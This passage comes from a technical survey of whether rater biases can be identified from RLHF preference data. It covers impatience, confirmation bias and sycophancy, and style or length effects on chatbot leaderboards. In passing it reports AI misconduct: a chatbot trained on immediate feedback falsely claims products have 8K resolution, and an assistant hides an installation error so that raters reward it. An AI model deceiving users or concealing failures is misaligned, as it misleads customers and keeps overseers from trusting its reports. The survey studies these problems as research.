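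The calculation also assumes that the outcome is worth the same whenever it arrives, and that the rater trusts it to arrive. Tax advice doesn't meet the first assumption, since it loses most of its value after the filing deadline. As for the second, a perfectly patient rater would produce exactly the log-odds in the table if they thought that a third of promised outcomes never come and that each step of waiting eliminates another 10% of the rest. Researchers therefore have to make the promise credible or ask raters how likely they think it is to be kept.

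### When usefulness always comes later

Now suppose that answers differ in how pleasant they are to read, which the rater feels at once, and in how useful they are, which always pays off one step later. Let w be the value the rater puts on a unit of usefulness. With β = 1 and pleasantness measured in units of utility, the log-odds of choosing x over y are

$$[\text{pleasantness}(x)-\text{pleasantness}(y)]+b\gamma w\,[\text{usefulness}(x)-\text{usefulness}(y)].$$

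The labels determine the product bγw but not the individual factors. For example, suppose X is more pleasant than Y by 0.5 and Y is more useful than X by one unit. If X wins 55% of the time (log-odds of 0.2), then bγw is 0.3. The rater may be patient and value usefulness at 0.3, or may value usefulness at 1.0 but give later benefits only 30% of their full weight. If later benefits counted in full, X would still win 55% of the time under the first explanation, but only 38% under the second. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs some comparisons in which the same usefulness arrives immediately.

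Comparisons of chatbot answers mostly resemble this second case. Some answers, such as a correct sum, are useful immediately, but the datasets don't record when a benefit arrives. Answers that help immediately also tend to come from different prompts than answers that help later, and a unit of usefulness may not be worth the same for both kinds of prompt.

The way developers model the data is a further obstacle. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) point out in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that chatbot training treats each answer as a single step. The sum of discounted rewards then has only one term, with a weight of γ⁰ = 1, so every discount factor predicts the same labels.

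Discounting may also be the wrong description of a paid rater who judges code for somebody else and will never maintain it. Such a rater isn't trading a present benefit against a later one, and may ignore the later one because it's hard to foresee.

### What a series of choices adds

Economists often have richer data, in which people choose repeatedly and each choice affects what they face next. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, assume the analyst knows how often people make each choice in each situation and how likely each choice is to lead to each new situation. Even then, every discount factor fits the data if the analyst can choose any utilities. Researchers usually assume a plausible value, such as 0.95.

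A common remedy is to find an excluded variable, one that changes what people can expect later but not what they get now. For example, a study of games consoles used the expected quality of future releases. If people respond to such a variable today, they must care about the future.

Abbring and Daljord prove that this can leave several discount factors that fit the data. Suppose the excluded variable adds 1 to utility one step from now and subtracts 1 the step after. Its effect on today's log-odds is γ − γ², so an observed effect of 0.16 fits both γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.8. The effect is small for a very impatient person, who gives little weight to either future change, and for a very patient one, for whom the two changes nearly cancel. They also show that the number of candidates is finite if we rule out values near 1. A second excluded variable can eliminate some candidates, because the true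 discount factor must fit the effects of both variables.

Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, extend the analysis to present bias. They assume people are sophisticated, meaning they foresee their own future present bias. Two excluded variables then usually narrow b and γ to a finite number of pairs. But in simulations the product bγ was easy to estimate and the separate factors were not, because the two are nearly interchangeable in the equations. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking instead for the reversals that define present bias, or for people who deliberately restrict their own later options, for example by locking away savings.

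*Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (Tsubota, 2022) uses changes in choices over time to obtain a single value for each discount factor when there is a known last period. It assumes that people are sophisticated (they foresee their own future short-sightedness), correctly predict what each choice leads to, and get the same utility from the same thing in every period.

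Most preference data have no such series, since a rater's choice in one comparison doesn't affect the next comparison. Arena conversations are an exception, but these methods also work only when situations recur, and Arena's prompts rarely do.

Skalse and Abate show that even knowing exactly how a person discounts may not be enough to infer what they value. In their example, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after exercising has a reward of 30. The person weights rewards by 1 now, 1/2 one step ahead and 1/3 two steps ahead. Before joining, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive person buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, while a resolute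 one sticks to the plan and exercises. The same rewards and discounting therefore produce three different behaviours, depending on how the person handles the change in their preferences.

Skalse and Abate then suppose that the analyst knows which type the person is and how likely they are to take each action in each situation. Even so, in nearly every environment, several reward functions fit this information but imply different behaviour under another discount function. Suppose a person gives half weight to a reward one step away. A reward of 1 for entering a room is then as attractive as a reward of 2 that arrives one step later regardless of what the person does in the room, so the analyst can't tell the two apart from the person's actions. Someone who didn't discount would value the delayed reward twice as much, so the analyst can't predict what this person would do without the bias.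 Comparing one outcome at several delays avoids the problem because it isolates the reward whose timing is in doubt.

### Reading a plan from a route

Actions can reveal more than final choices do, because people sometimes act to protect themselves from temptation. Evans and colleagues imagine two people walking to lunch. The shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. One person takes it and ends up eating doughnuts, while the other takes a detour and reaches the café. The first looks like a naive planner, who fails to foresee temptation, and the second like a sophisticated planner, who foresees it and avoids it.

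Their program considers many combinations of preferences, beliefs, noise and planner type, and calculates the probability of each given the route. Every restaurant has an immediate and a delayed utility, so doughnuts can be tempting but worse overall. In one test, the walker ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the detour. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of 50 human judges agreed. A program that allowed only for random errors would have inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

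A probability of 0.59 is not strong evidence, and it depends on the analyst's prior assumptions. It rises if the analyst considers large random errors less likely beforehand. The walker was also fictional, so Evans and colleagues could compare the program only with people's intuitions. When judges didn't know what the walker knew, many offered other explanations, such as the walker not realising that a closer doughnut shop was open. The useful evidence was the detour, but a preference label would record only what the walker ate.

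### Do raters already count what happens next?

Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour. They usually assume that raters judge a clip by its partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in the clip fall short of the best ones. If every action has a certain result,

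$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-[\text{rewards in the clip}+V(\text{end})],$$

where V is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from that point on.

Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 until a vehicle reaches its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. The partial return is −2 in both, so raters who judged by partial return would be indifferent. The regret is 0 for the first clip and 4 for the second, because the vehicle has wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. In another pair, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall, and the other shows a car that has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The speeding car has the higher partial return because it hasn't hit anything yet, but a rater who preferred that clip would be about as short-sighted as possible.

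Knox and colleagues tested which account fits people better by teaching 50 participants the rewards in a delivery game and collecting 1,812 comparisons from them. The average penalty for wrong predictions was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. Raters therefore seem to look beyond the end of a clip. The researchers could test this because they had set the rewards themselves. When the rewards are unknown, a different reward may explain the same choices.

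For chatbots, both accounts fit the labels equally well and lead to the same training code. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the choice between them still matters. Suppose raters prefer a reply that asks a clarifying question to one that guesses. They may like the question for itself, or they may see that it will lead to a better answer. If they judge each reply only for itself, a chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring reply ignores the rest of the conversation, as if the discount factor γ were 0. If they judge by regret, the score already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so the chatbot is right to choose the highest-scoring reply.

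The second reading is reassuring only if raters can recognise good decisions, and Knox and colleagues accept that this is less likely when raters lack expertise. For example, a rater who can't tell whether code will be maintainable can't account for maintainability when judging regret.

Researchers have also tried to change how people judge, so that their choices fit the assumed account. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* showed raters either the partial return or the regret of each clip beside it. In a second experiment, groups of ten people learned to calculate one of these statistics, practised with feedback and then compared 50 pairs of clips. Both groups followed the account they had learned more closely than an untrained group did. But when other people trained in the delivery game and then judged clips from a spaceship game, only the training in partial return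 carried over. The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Untrained people also already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

A third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but detectably towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no detectable effect on how closely people followed regret.

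Developers can therefore influence how far ahead raters look. Their influence doesn't show how short-sighted raters are when left alone, because raters who are asked about immediate outcomes are making a different judgement. Getting raters to choose more as an account of choice predicts also doesn't guarantee better training. The people who learned partial return followed it well, but the rewards inferred from their choices often led to poor driving.

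### Showing raters the consequences

Another approach is to ask for a judgement only after the consequences are known or have been simulated. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with shopping chatbots, using a language model as the customer. In one version of the training, the model compared two conversations as soon as they ended. In the other, it first learned something about how the purchase had turned out.

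When the chatbot was trained on immediate feedback, the customer's satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. In one example, this chatbot falsely said that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated the chatbot out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return the product. The real value of a decision was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying an unsuitable product, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one, depending on the price.

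| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so they didn't show which chatbot was better. The shoppers had been told to look for a feature such as 8K resolution, and the first chatbot misled them about whether they were getting it, so impatience can't explain the ratings. An analyst who fitted a discounting model to these ratings could easily mistake the shoppers' false belief for impatience, or for not caring about the resolution.

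Raters give hindsight feedback after seeing the outcome of a choice, which removes the effects of both discounting and poor foresight. This feedback can therefore correct a short-sighted choice without showing which of the two caused it. To find out, researchers could add a group of raters who learn in advance, from a source they trust, what will happen and when. If these raters still neglect the later outcome, poor foresight isn't the reason.

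How well the correction works depends on the consequences that raters see. Liang and colleagues argue that a simulation can contain errors without rewarding deception, because it doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. But a simulation that was wrong about how code holds up over time, for example, would still mislead raters. Liang and colleagues also accept that long chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations than a purchase does. Luck is also a problem, because a rater who sees a lottery ticket win may approve of the advice to buy it.

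### Which data are enough

Preference labels alone can't reveal short-sightedness if pleasant effects always come first and useful ones later. Timestamps don't help, because they record when the rater voted, not when the benefits arrive. Logged data would be enough only if the log included each outcome's delay and the same outcomes came at different delays. Designed comparisons of one outcome at three delays can detect and measure present bias, as long as the outcome keeps its value and raters trust that it will arrive. Researchers can check that trust by asking raters what they expect. Correcting the choices requires a normative assumption about whether to remove only the present bias or all discounting. Feedback given after raters see accurate consequences can correct choices even when nobody knows whether impatience or poor foresight distorted them.

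## Can confirmation bias be told apart from sincere belief?

A false belief can look like impatience, as it did among the shoppers who gave a misleading chatbot good ratings. Beliefs, true or false, can also look like confirmation bias. Suppose a rater is sure that a diet works and prefers an answer that praises it to one that says it does nothing. The rater may think the first answer is true, may enjoy being agreed with, or may have come to believe in the diet by discounting the evidence against it. All three can produce the same choices.

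### Belief, taste and evidence

Let q be how likely the rater thinks it is that the diet works, w the weight the rater gives to accuracy, and a the rater's taste for agreement. One answer is accurate if the diet works and the other if it doesn't, so the log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=w\,[q-(1-q)]+a.$$

Suppose w is 2.5. A rater who is 90% sure and has no taste for agreement favours the agreeing answer with log-odds of 2.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.0. A rater who is 70% sure gets 2.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 1.0 from accuracy, and a taste for agreement that adds 1.0 brings the total to 2.0. Both choose the agreeing answer 88% of the time. Without the taste for agreement, the second rater would choose it 73% of the time.

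An analyst who knows w can separate these two raters by asking how sure they are. If w is unknown, the analyst needs raters with different levels of confidence. For example, if everyone has w = 2.5 and a = 1.0, the log-odds are 2.0 for raters who are 70% sure and 3.0 for those who are 90% sure. The bracket in the formula rises by 0.4 between the two groups and the log-odds rise by 1.0, so w is 1.0/0.4 = 2.5, which leaves 1.0 for a. This method assumes that more confident raters don't enjoy agreement more. If the taste for agreement grows in proportion to the bracket, the analyst can't distinguish it from a greater concern for accuracy.

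Stated beliefs don't show whether a rater formed them fairly. Suppose Ana and Ben both start out 50% sure that a diet works, and each study they read is three times as likely to reach a correct conclusion as a wrong one. Ana reads three favourable studies and one unfavourable one. Her odds become 3 × 3 × 3 ÷ 3 = 9 to 1, so she is 90% sure. Ben reads two of each, which should leave his odds even, but he ignores the unfavourable ones and also ends up at 9 to 1. Ana and Ben report the same belief and make the same choices. If Ben had weighed the evidence fairly and had no taste for agreement, he would have chosen each answer half the time, but the analyst can't work this out without knowing what he read.

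*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar example about reports of election irregularities. An analyst who starts with a strong opinion and updates it correctly may reach the same conclusion as one who searches the reports for support.

Researchers can better distinguish confirmation bias from sincere belief if they control the evidence. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) describes a design in which participants first give a median estimate of some quantity, the number that they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message that the truth is higher or lower than their estimate, and judge whether to believe it. Participants have no reason to trust one message more than the other, so if they do, they are probably motivated to believe it. But the design isn't a complete test for confirmation bias, because people who merely give too much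 weight to their existing opinion would trust the two messages equally, as unbiased people would.

### Do raters reward agreement?

The best-known evidence from real preference labels comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). Sycophancy includes telling users what they want to hear instead of the truth. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, better written or funnier. One feature was which response "agrees better with the preferences, biases, and beliefs explicitly stated by the human", and another was which agrees better with those the human only implied. They then fitted a model in which the log-odds that a response is preferred are a weighted sum of these features.

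The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in new pairs, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, or 0.24 in log-odds for a rise from 50% to 56%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though an authoritative tone was sometimes more predictive. Truthful responses also won more often.

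The coefficient on "matches the user's beliefs" shows that raters tended to choose the response that agreed more with the user when GPT-4 had judged the two responses alike in other respects, but it doesn't show why. The question put to GPT-4 covered preferences as well as beliefs, so a response that gave a vegetarian a vegetarian recipe would count as a match. The feature also describes the user's beliefs, while confirmation bias concerns the rater's. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), HH-RLHF raters were told to choose as if they had written the requests, so a rater could favour agreement without sharing the belief.

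Even raters who care only about truth will favour responses that agree with the user if users are usually right. Suppose the user is right in 80% of pairs and truth adds 1.0 to a response's log-odds of being chosen. Raters would then choose the agreeing response 64% of the time, even with no preference for agreement itself. Sharma and colleagues included truthfulness as a separate feature, but this helps only where GPT-4 could tell which response was true. Where it couldn't, part of the effect of truth would be counted as an effect of agreement.

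In another test, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, and asked five crowd workers to choose between a response that corrected the user and one that argued for the misconception. The misleading responses were unusually strong, because a reward model had picked each from 4,096 attempts. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. They weren't the users who had stated the misconceptions, so when they chose a misleading response, it probably wasn't because they wanted support. They may have already shared the misconception or found the argument for it convincing, but nobody recorded what they believed beforehand.

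*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes raters who favour supportive answers from raters who favour answers that match their own beliefs. Researchers could look for the difference by having the person who wrote a prompt and an independent person judge the same responses. If the writer more strongly favours responses that agree with the claim in the prompt, the writer may enjoy agreement more or may be surer of the claim, so researchers would still have to ask both people what they believe.

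### Newer evidence on true and false claims

Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention a later study by Cheng and colleagues, which found slightly more flattery and validation in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues went further and separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. An AI grader assessed the user's claims in 41,783 examples from three datasets and rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also flagged responses that failed to challenge a claim that needed correction. The grader agreed with the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 test items.

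| Share of all pairs | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| The loser agreed more | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Only the winner agreed when it shouldn't have | 8.8% | 10.9% | 6.6% |
| Only the loser agreed when it shouldn't have | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.5% |

Preferred responses agreed more often than rejected ones, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gaps for unwarranted agreement were only 0.1 to 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter.

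However, those last gaps are small partly because both responses usually got the same verdict. When only one response agreed without good reason, it won 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. When one response simply agreed more than the other, it won 59%, 59% and 52% of the time. Raters in HH-RLHF and Arena rewarded unwarranted agreement almost as much as agreement in general. If they had cared only about truth and could recognise it, the response that agreed without good reason would have lost more often than it won.

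In Arena, when only one response wrongly challenged a correct claim, it lost 74% of the time. Agreement and correctness both favour the agreeing response in these pairs, and its log-odds of winning are 1.05. When the claim is wrong, agreement still favours the agreeing response but correctness favours the other, and the log-odds are 0.21. Half the sum of these figures gives a rough estimate of 0.63 for the effect of agreement, and half the difference gives 0.42 for correctness. The two groups of pairs come from different conversations, so these estimates could be quite inaccurate.

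Even if the estimate is right, the 0.63 isn't a measure of confirmation bias. Arena's visitors write their own prompts, and someone who makes a false claim probably believes it, so they may sincerely judge the agreeing response to be more accurate. The grader's labels show which claims are false but not whether the visitor thought they were.

Among correct claims in Arena, the gap in favour of agreement was 21.8 points when users seemed closed to disagreement and 13.4 points when they invited criticism. Agreement was appropriate in both groups, so accuracy alone doesn't obviously explain the difference. It could reflect a taste for agreement or greater confidence among users who didn't want to argue.

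The results also varied with the dataset. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of agreement in Arena and 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena's voters may pick what they personally like, while Community Alignment's raters may pay more attention to values. A coefficient from one dataset therefore shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of human raters.

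### Confirmation bias in a series of choices

The argument so far concerns beliefs that raters already hold. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models how a bias affects beliefs as they form. A user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates. After each choice, the user perceives a success or a failure, perhaps wrongly, and updates their beliefs as if the perception were correct. The user then draws a success rate for each option from those beliefs and chooses the option with the highest draw. An observer sees only the choices.

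In one version the user has a static bias, which doesn't depend on what the user believes. The user recognises a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option with true success rate μ then seems to succeed at the rate

$$\nu=u\mu+v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose two options succeed 60% and 40% of the time, with u = 0.9 and v = 0.3. To the user, they seem to succeed at rates of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.66 and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.54. Biechy and colleagues prove that this user makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased user whose options really succeed 66% and 54% of the time.

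The proof goes one round at a time. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they are equally likely to make each first choice. Whatever they choose, they are equally likely to perceive a success, so their beliefs change in the same way. The same is true of every later round. An observer who doesn't know the true rates therefore can't do better than guess which user is biased, no matter how many choices they see.

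This bias still leaves the options in the right order, but others don't. With u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, the better option would seem to succeed 50% of the time and the worse one 60%. The user would come to prefer the worse option, and this would look like sensible learning to the observer. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could identify the bias.

A static bias isn't really confirmation bias, because it distorts evidence in the same way whatever the user believes. Biechy and colleagues therefore also model a belief-dependent bias, in which users always recognise successes but are less likely to recognise a failure the more they expect a success. In one simulation, a user who expected an option to succeed 90% of the time recognised only 1% of its failures. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs of that simulation, the user became locked into an option that succeeded only 50% of the time, although the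 best option succeeded 80% of the time.

To detect this bias, the observer makes one option fail every time. Suppose the user initially expects that option to succeed 83% of the time and two alternatives to succeed 33% and 38% of the time. After 16 failures, an unbiased user will have lowered the 83% estimate to 23% and will probably switch. A user who perceived every failure as a success will have raised it to 95% and will probably stay. In the simulations, the observer could tell with 95% accuracy whether a user was biased after about 16 rounds if it forced the user to keep trying the option. Letting users choose freely increased this to 27 rounds, but unbiased users experienced fewer forced failures (9.6 on average instead of 16.1).

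The test was quick partly because the bias was extreme. At the start, these users recognised only about one failure in 3,600. With a much weaker bias, the forced version reached 95% accuracy in about 24 rounds, but the free-choice version didn't reach it within 600. When Biechy and colleagues had a small language model, Qwen3-4B, play the user, it reported at most 35% of failures as successes.

Two questions remain open:

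- Biechy and colleagues don't know whether an observer could identify a belief-dependent bias from choices alone, without forcing any failures. Their theorem about choices covers only the static bias.
- They also don't know which interventions would identify a static bias in a user who sometimes mistakes failures for successes. If the user never does (v = 0), forced failures reveal nothing, because biased and unbiased users both see them correctly.

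All the users were simulated, and Biechy and colleagues accept that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away. They also say that researchers should never fabricate outcomes. The model describes repeated choices with outcomes, but a rater who compares two answers usually doesn't find out whether the chosen one was good, so there is no outcome to misperceive or change.

A closer equivalent for raters would be to show them real evidence against a belief and measure how much their choices change. In the diet example, one more unfavourable study should lower Ana's odds from 9 to 1 (90%) to 3 to 1 (75%). With w = 2.5 and no taste for agreement, Ana would then choose the agreeing answer 78% of the time instead of 88%. If Ana's choices didn't change, Ana might have discounted the study because of its conclusion or had a good reason to distrust it. Researchers could check by showing other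 raters a study with the same methods and the opposite result.

### Beliefs about what raters can't see

Raters also rely on beliefs when they don't see everything an AI system did. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that tries to install software and fails. In one version the rater sees the error message, and in the other the assistant hides it. A rater who sees no error can't tell whether the installation failed or the assistant left the computer alone.

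Lang and colleagues assume that raters choose by expected value, given what they believe happened. Suppose an untouched computer is worth 2.0 more to the rater than a failed installation, and a rater who sees no error thinks there is a 90% chance that the computer is untouched. With β = 1, the log-odds of choosing the version with the hidden error are 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8, so the rater chooses it 86% of the time. Both installations failed, so a rater who knew this and cared only about the state of the computer would be indifferent. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to reward hidden errors, even though the rater doesn't value hidden errors in themselves.

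An analyst who knows the rater's beliefs can sometimes work back to the values. Here, dividing 1.8 by 0.9 gives the correct 2.0. But Lang and colleagues prove that in other cases the values remain ambiguous. For example, if two outcomes always look the same to the rater, and the rater always thinks they are equally likely, the analyst can learn only the average of their values from the choices, not which outcome the rater prefers.

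A rater's beliefs about an AI system's abilities can affect their preferences even when the rater sees everything the system did. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, illustrate this with a self-driving car that can take either a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer route. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly should prefer the cliff road, while a rater who expects mistakes should prefer the detour. The regret account of how raters judge clips assumes that the system will behave as well as possible after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues replace this assumption with the behaviour the rater expects.

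Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea by randomly assigning people to watch a video of the car driving well, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster and a more cautious way to drive the same route legally. The researchers recruited 259 people and analysed 138 of them, mainly because many failed attention and data-quality checks. They counted only answers given with extremely high confidence.

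People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash was the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the other person was, which counts as a small effect. Neither group differed detectably from people who saw no video. The crash may also have made people more nervous about driving in general, so beliefs about the car may not explain the whole effect. But people who saw the crash wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities.

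A rater who has watched a video of a self-driving car crashing has learned something about how it drives, and it's reasonable to take this into account. An analyst who ignored the rater's beliefs about the car might conclude that the crash had made people value safety more, or might see a framing effect if they regarded the video as an irrelevant frame. Whether the rater's choices are mistaken depends on how well the car will drive after training. In a simple simulation where a trained agent moved at random half the time, the agent scored higher on average when raters knew about the random moves (−7.4) than when they assumed perfect control (−8.5).

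### Which data are enough

Preference labels can't show whether raters favour an agreeing answer because they believe it, enjoy agreement or have discounted contrary evidence, even when combined with rater identities and timestamps. Knowing which claims are true can reveal that raters favour false answers that agree with them, but not why. Researchers can detect and measure a taste for agreement from raters' stated beliefs if raters report them accurately, differ in confidence, and don't enjoy agreement more when they are surer. Deciding whether to remove that taste requires a normative assumption. To detect and measure bias in how raters form beliefs, researchers need to know what evidence the raters saw and how much it should have changed their beliefs, which usually means providing the evidence in an experiment. Correcting for this bias also requires an estimate of what each rater would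 have believed after weighing the evidence fairly.

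## Is a preference for long or confident answers a bias?

In the HH-RLHF data, an authoritative tone sometimes predicted raters' choices better than agreement with the user did. Raters also tend to choose answers that are longer or have more formatting. These effects are easy to measure, because an analyst can count an answer's words or headings after the vote. It is harder to tell whether they are biases, because a longer answer may contain more of what the rater wants, and a writer who sounds sure may have good reason to be.

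### Measuring the effect of length

The usual method adds a term for length to the Bradley-Terry model. With β = 1,

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=u(x)-u(y)+w\,[\text{length}(x)-\text{length}(y)],$$

where w is the weight on length. If every answer has its own utility, the utilities can absorb the effect of length and the labels can't determine w, as Xu and colleagues found with AI judges. Leaderboards avoid this problem by giving each AI model a single utility for all its answers. They can then estimate w from comparisons in which the same two models differ in length by varying amounts.

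Suppose model A beats model B 73% of the time when A's answer is 200 words longer (log-odds of 1.0) and 55% of the time when it is 200 words shorter (log-odds of 0.2). The log-odds differ by 0.8 over a 400-word change in length, so the length weight w is 0.2 per 100 words. At equal length, the log-odds would be 0.6 and A would win 65% of the time. If A's answers had always been 200 words longer, we would observe only the log-odds of 1.0. A could then be better by 1.0 log-odds with no effect of length, or no better than B with w equal to 0.5 per 100 words.

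This calculation assumes that A's long answers are as good as its short ones, apart from their length. But A's longer answers may also contain more useful material. If 100 extra words usually contain material worth 0.15 to the rater, and length itself adds only 0.05, the estimated length effect is still 0.2 per 100 words. An analyst who subtracted the whole effect from an answer 200 words longer would remove 0.4, of which 0.3 was real value.

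### How leaderboards adjust for style

In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added length and three kinds of formatting (headers, bold text and lists) to the model behind Arena's rankings. They divide the difference in length by the two answers' total length, so the difference between 20 and 40 tokens (words or parts of words) is large (0.33), while the difference between 500 and 520 is small (0.02). In the adjusted rankings, which LMSYS published in August 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose, and tied for first place on hard prompts.

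In April 2025, LMArena also adjusted its ranking for emoji and tone. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports a coefficient of 0.238 for length and at most 0.029 for any kind of formatting or positive tone, so length mattered at least eight times as much as any of these. After the adjustment, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar leaderboard. A model won 20% of the time when its answer was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival's, and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. (Users could also declare a tie.) These raw figures don't allow for the possibility that the wordier models were better, but the ranking does, by adding length, formatting and loading time to the regression:

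| Model | Rank without adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for loading time | Adjusted for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 9 |

Users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. This may be a bias, since hardly anyone wants to wait, and Scale AI suggests that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought. But extended thinking takes time and also improved Claude's answers to difficult prompts, so subtracting the effect of loading time may remove some of that improvement.

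The same difficulty arises with another of Arena's adjustments. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena began in May 2026 to correct for an advantage that models had when an earlier answer in the conversation came from the same company. Arena calls this advantage a bias, but in 2025 it had found that Gemini models did better when the earlier answers also came from Gemini models, and it took this as a sign that they perform better in such conversations. If so, the correction removes a real difference in quality from the scores.

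The effect of style also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to showing unadjusted scores by default on its search leaderboard, because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. For text, the adjusted ranking was the default in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*. Arena publishes both adjusted and unadjusted scores.

### Unconfoundedness and overlap

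Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out when data like these show what causes a choice. They treat the prompt and its two answers like a treatment in a medical trial, and the rater's choice like the patient's outcome. Each rater would make some choice for every possible pair of answers, but the data contain choices only for the pairs that the rater saw. To infer the other choices, an analyst needs two conditions:

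- **Unconfoundedness** means that the pair a rater sees is unrelated to how that rater would choose. It can fail when people judge answers to their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and are more likely than other people to like such answers. An analyst who ignored this could wrongly conclude that most people want jargon in answers about niche topics. Recording who is an expert would allow a separate estimate for each group.
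- **Overlap** means that every combination of the features that matter has some chance of appearing, for every kind of rater. It can fail when complete answers are almost never concise. The data then can't show whether raters want completeness or length.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of weak overlap with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores answers for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated labels from a known rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following the rest. They trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two features were correlated to different degrees. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63. When the correlation in the training pairs rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs like them fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions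 better, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would hardly notice the problem.

A second experiment used HH-RLHF, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each group with its own kind of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version to which Siththaranjan and colleagues had added artificial labels for the missing combinations of prompt and criterion, such as helpfulness judgements on prompts meant to elicit harm. When the training data contained none of these combinations, three reward model designs predicted them with 54% to 55% accuracy, close to the 50% expected by chance. A better design helped only when the training data included some of them. When they made up a tenth of the data, a design that discouraged the model from using the type of prompt reached 58.9%, against 55.9% for the simplest design.

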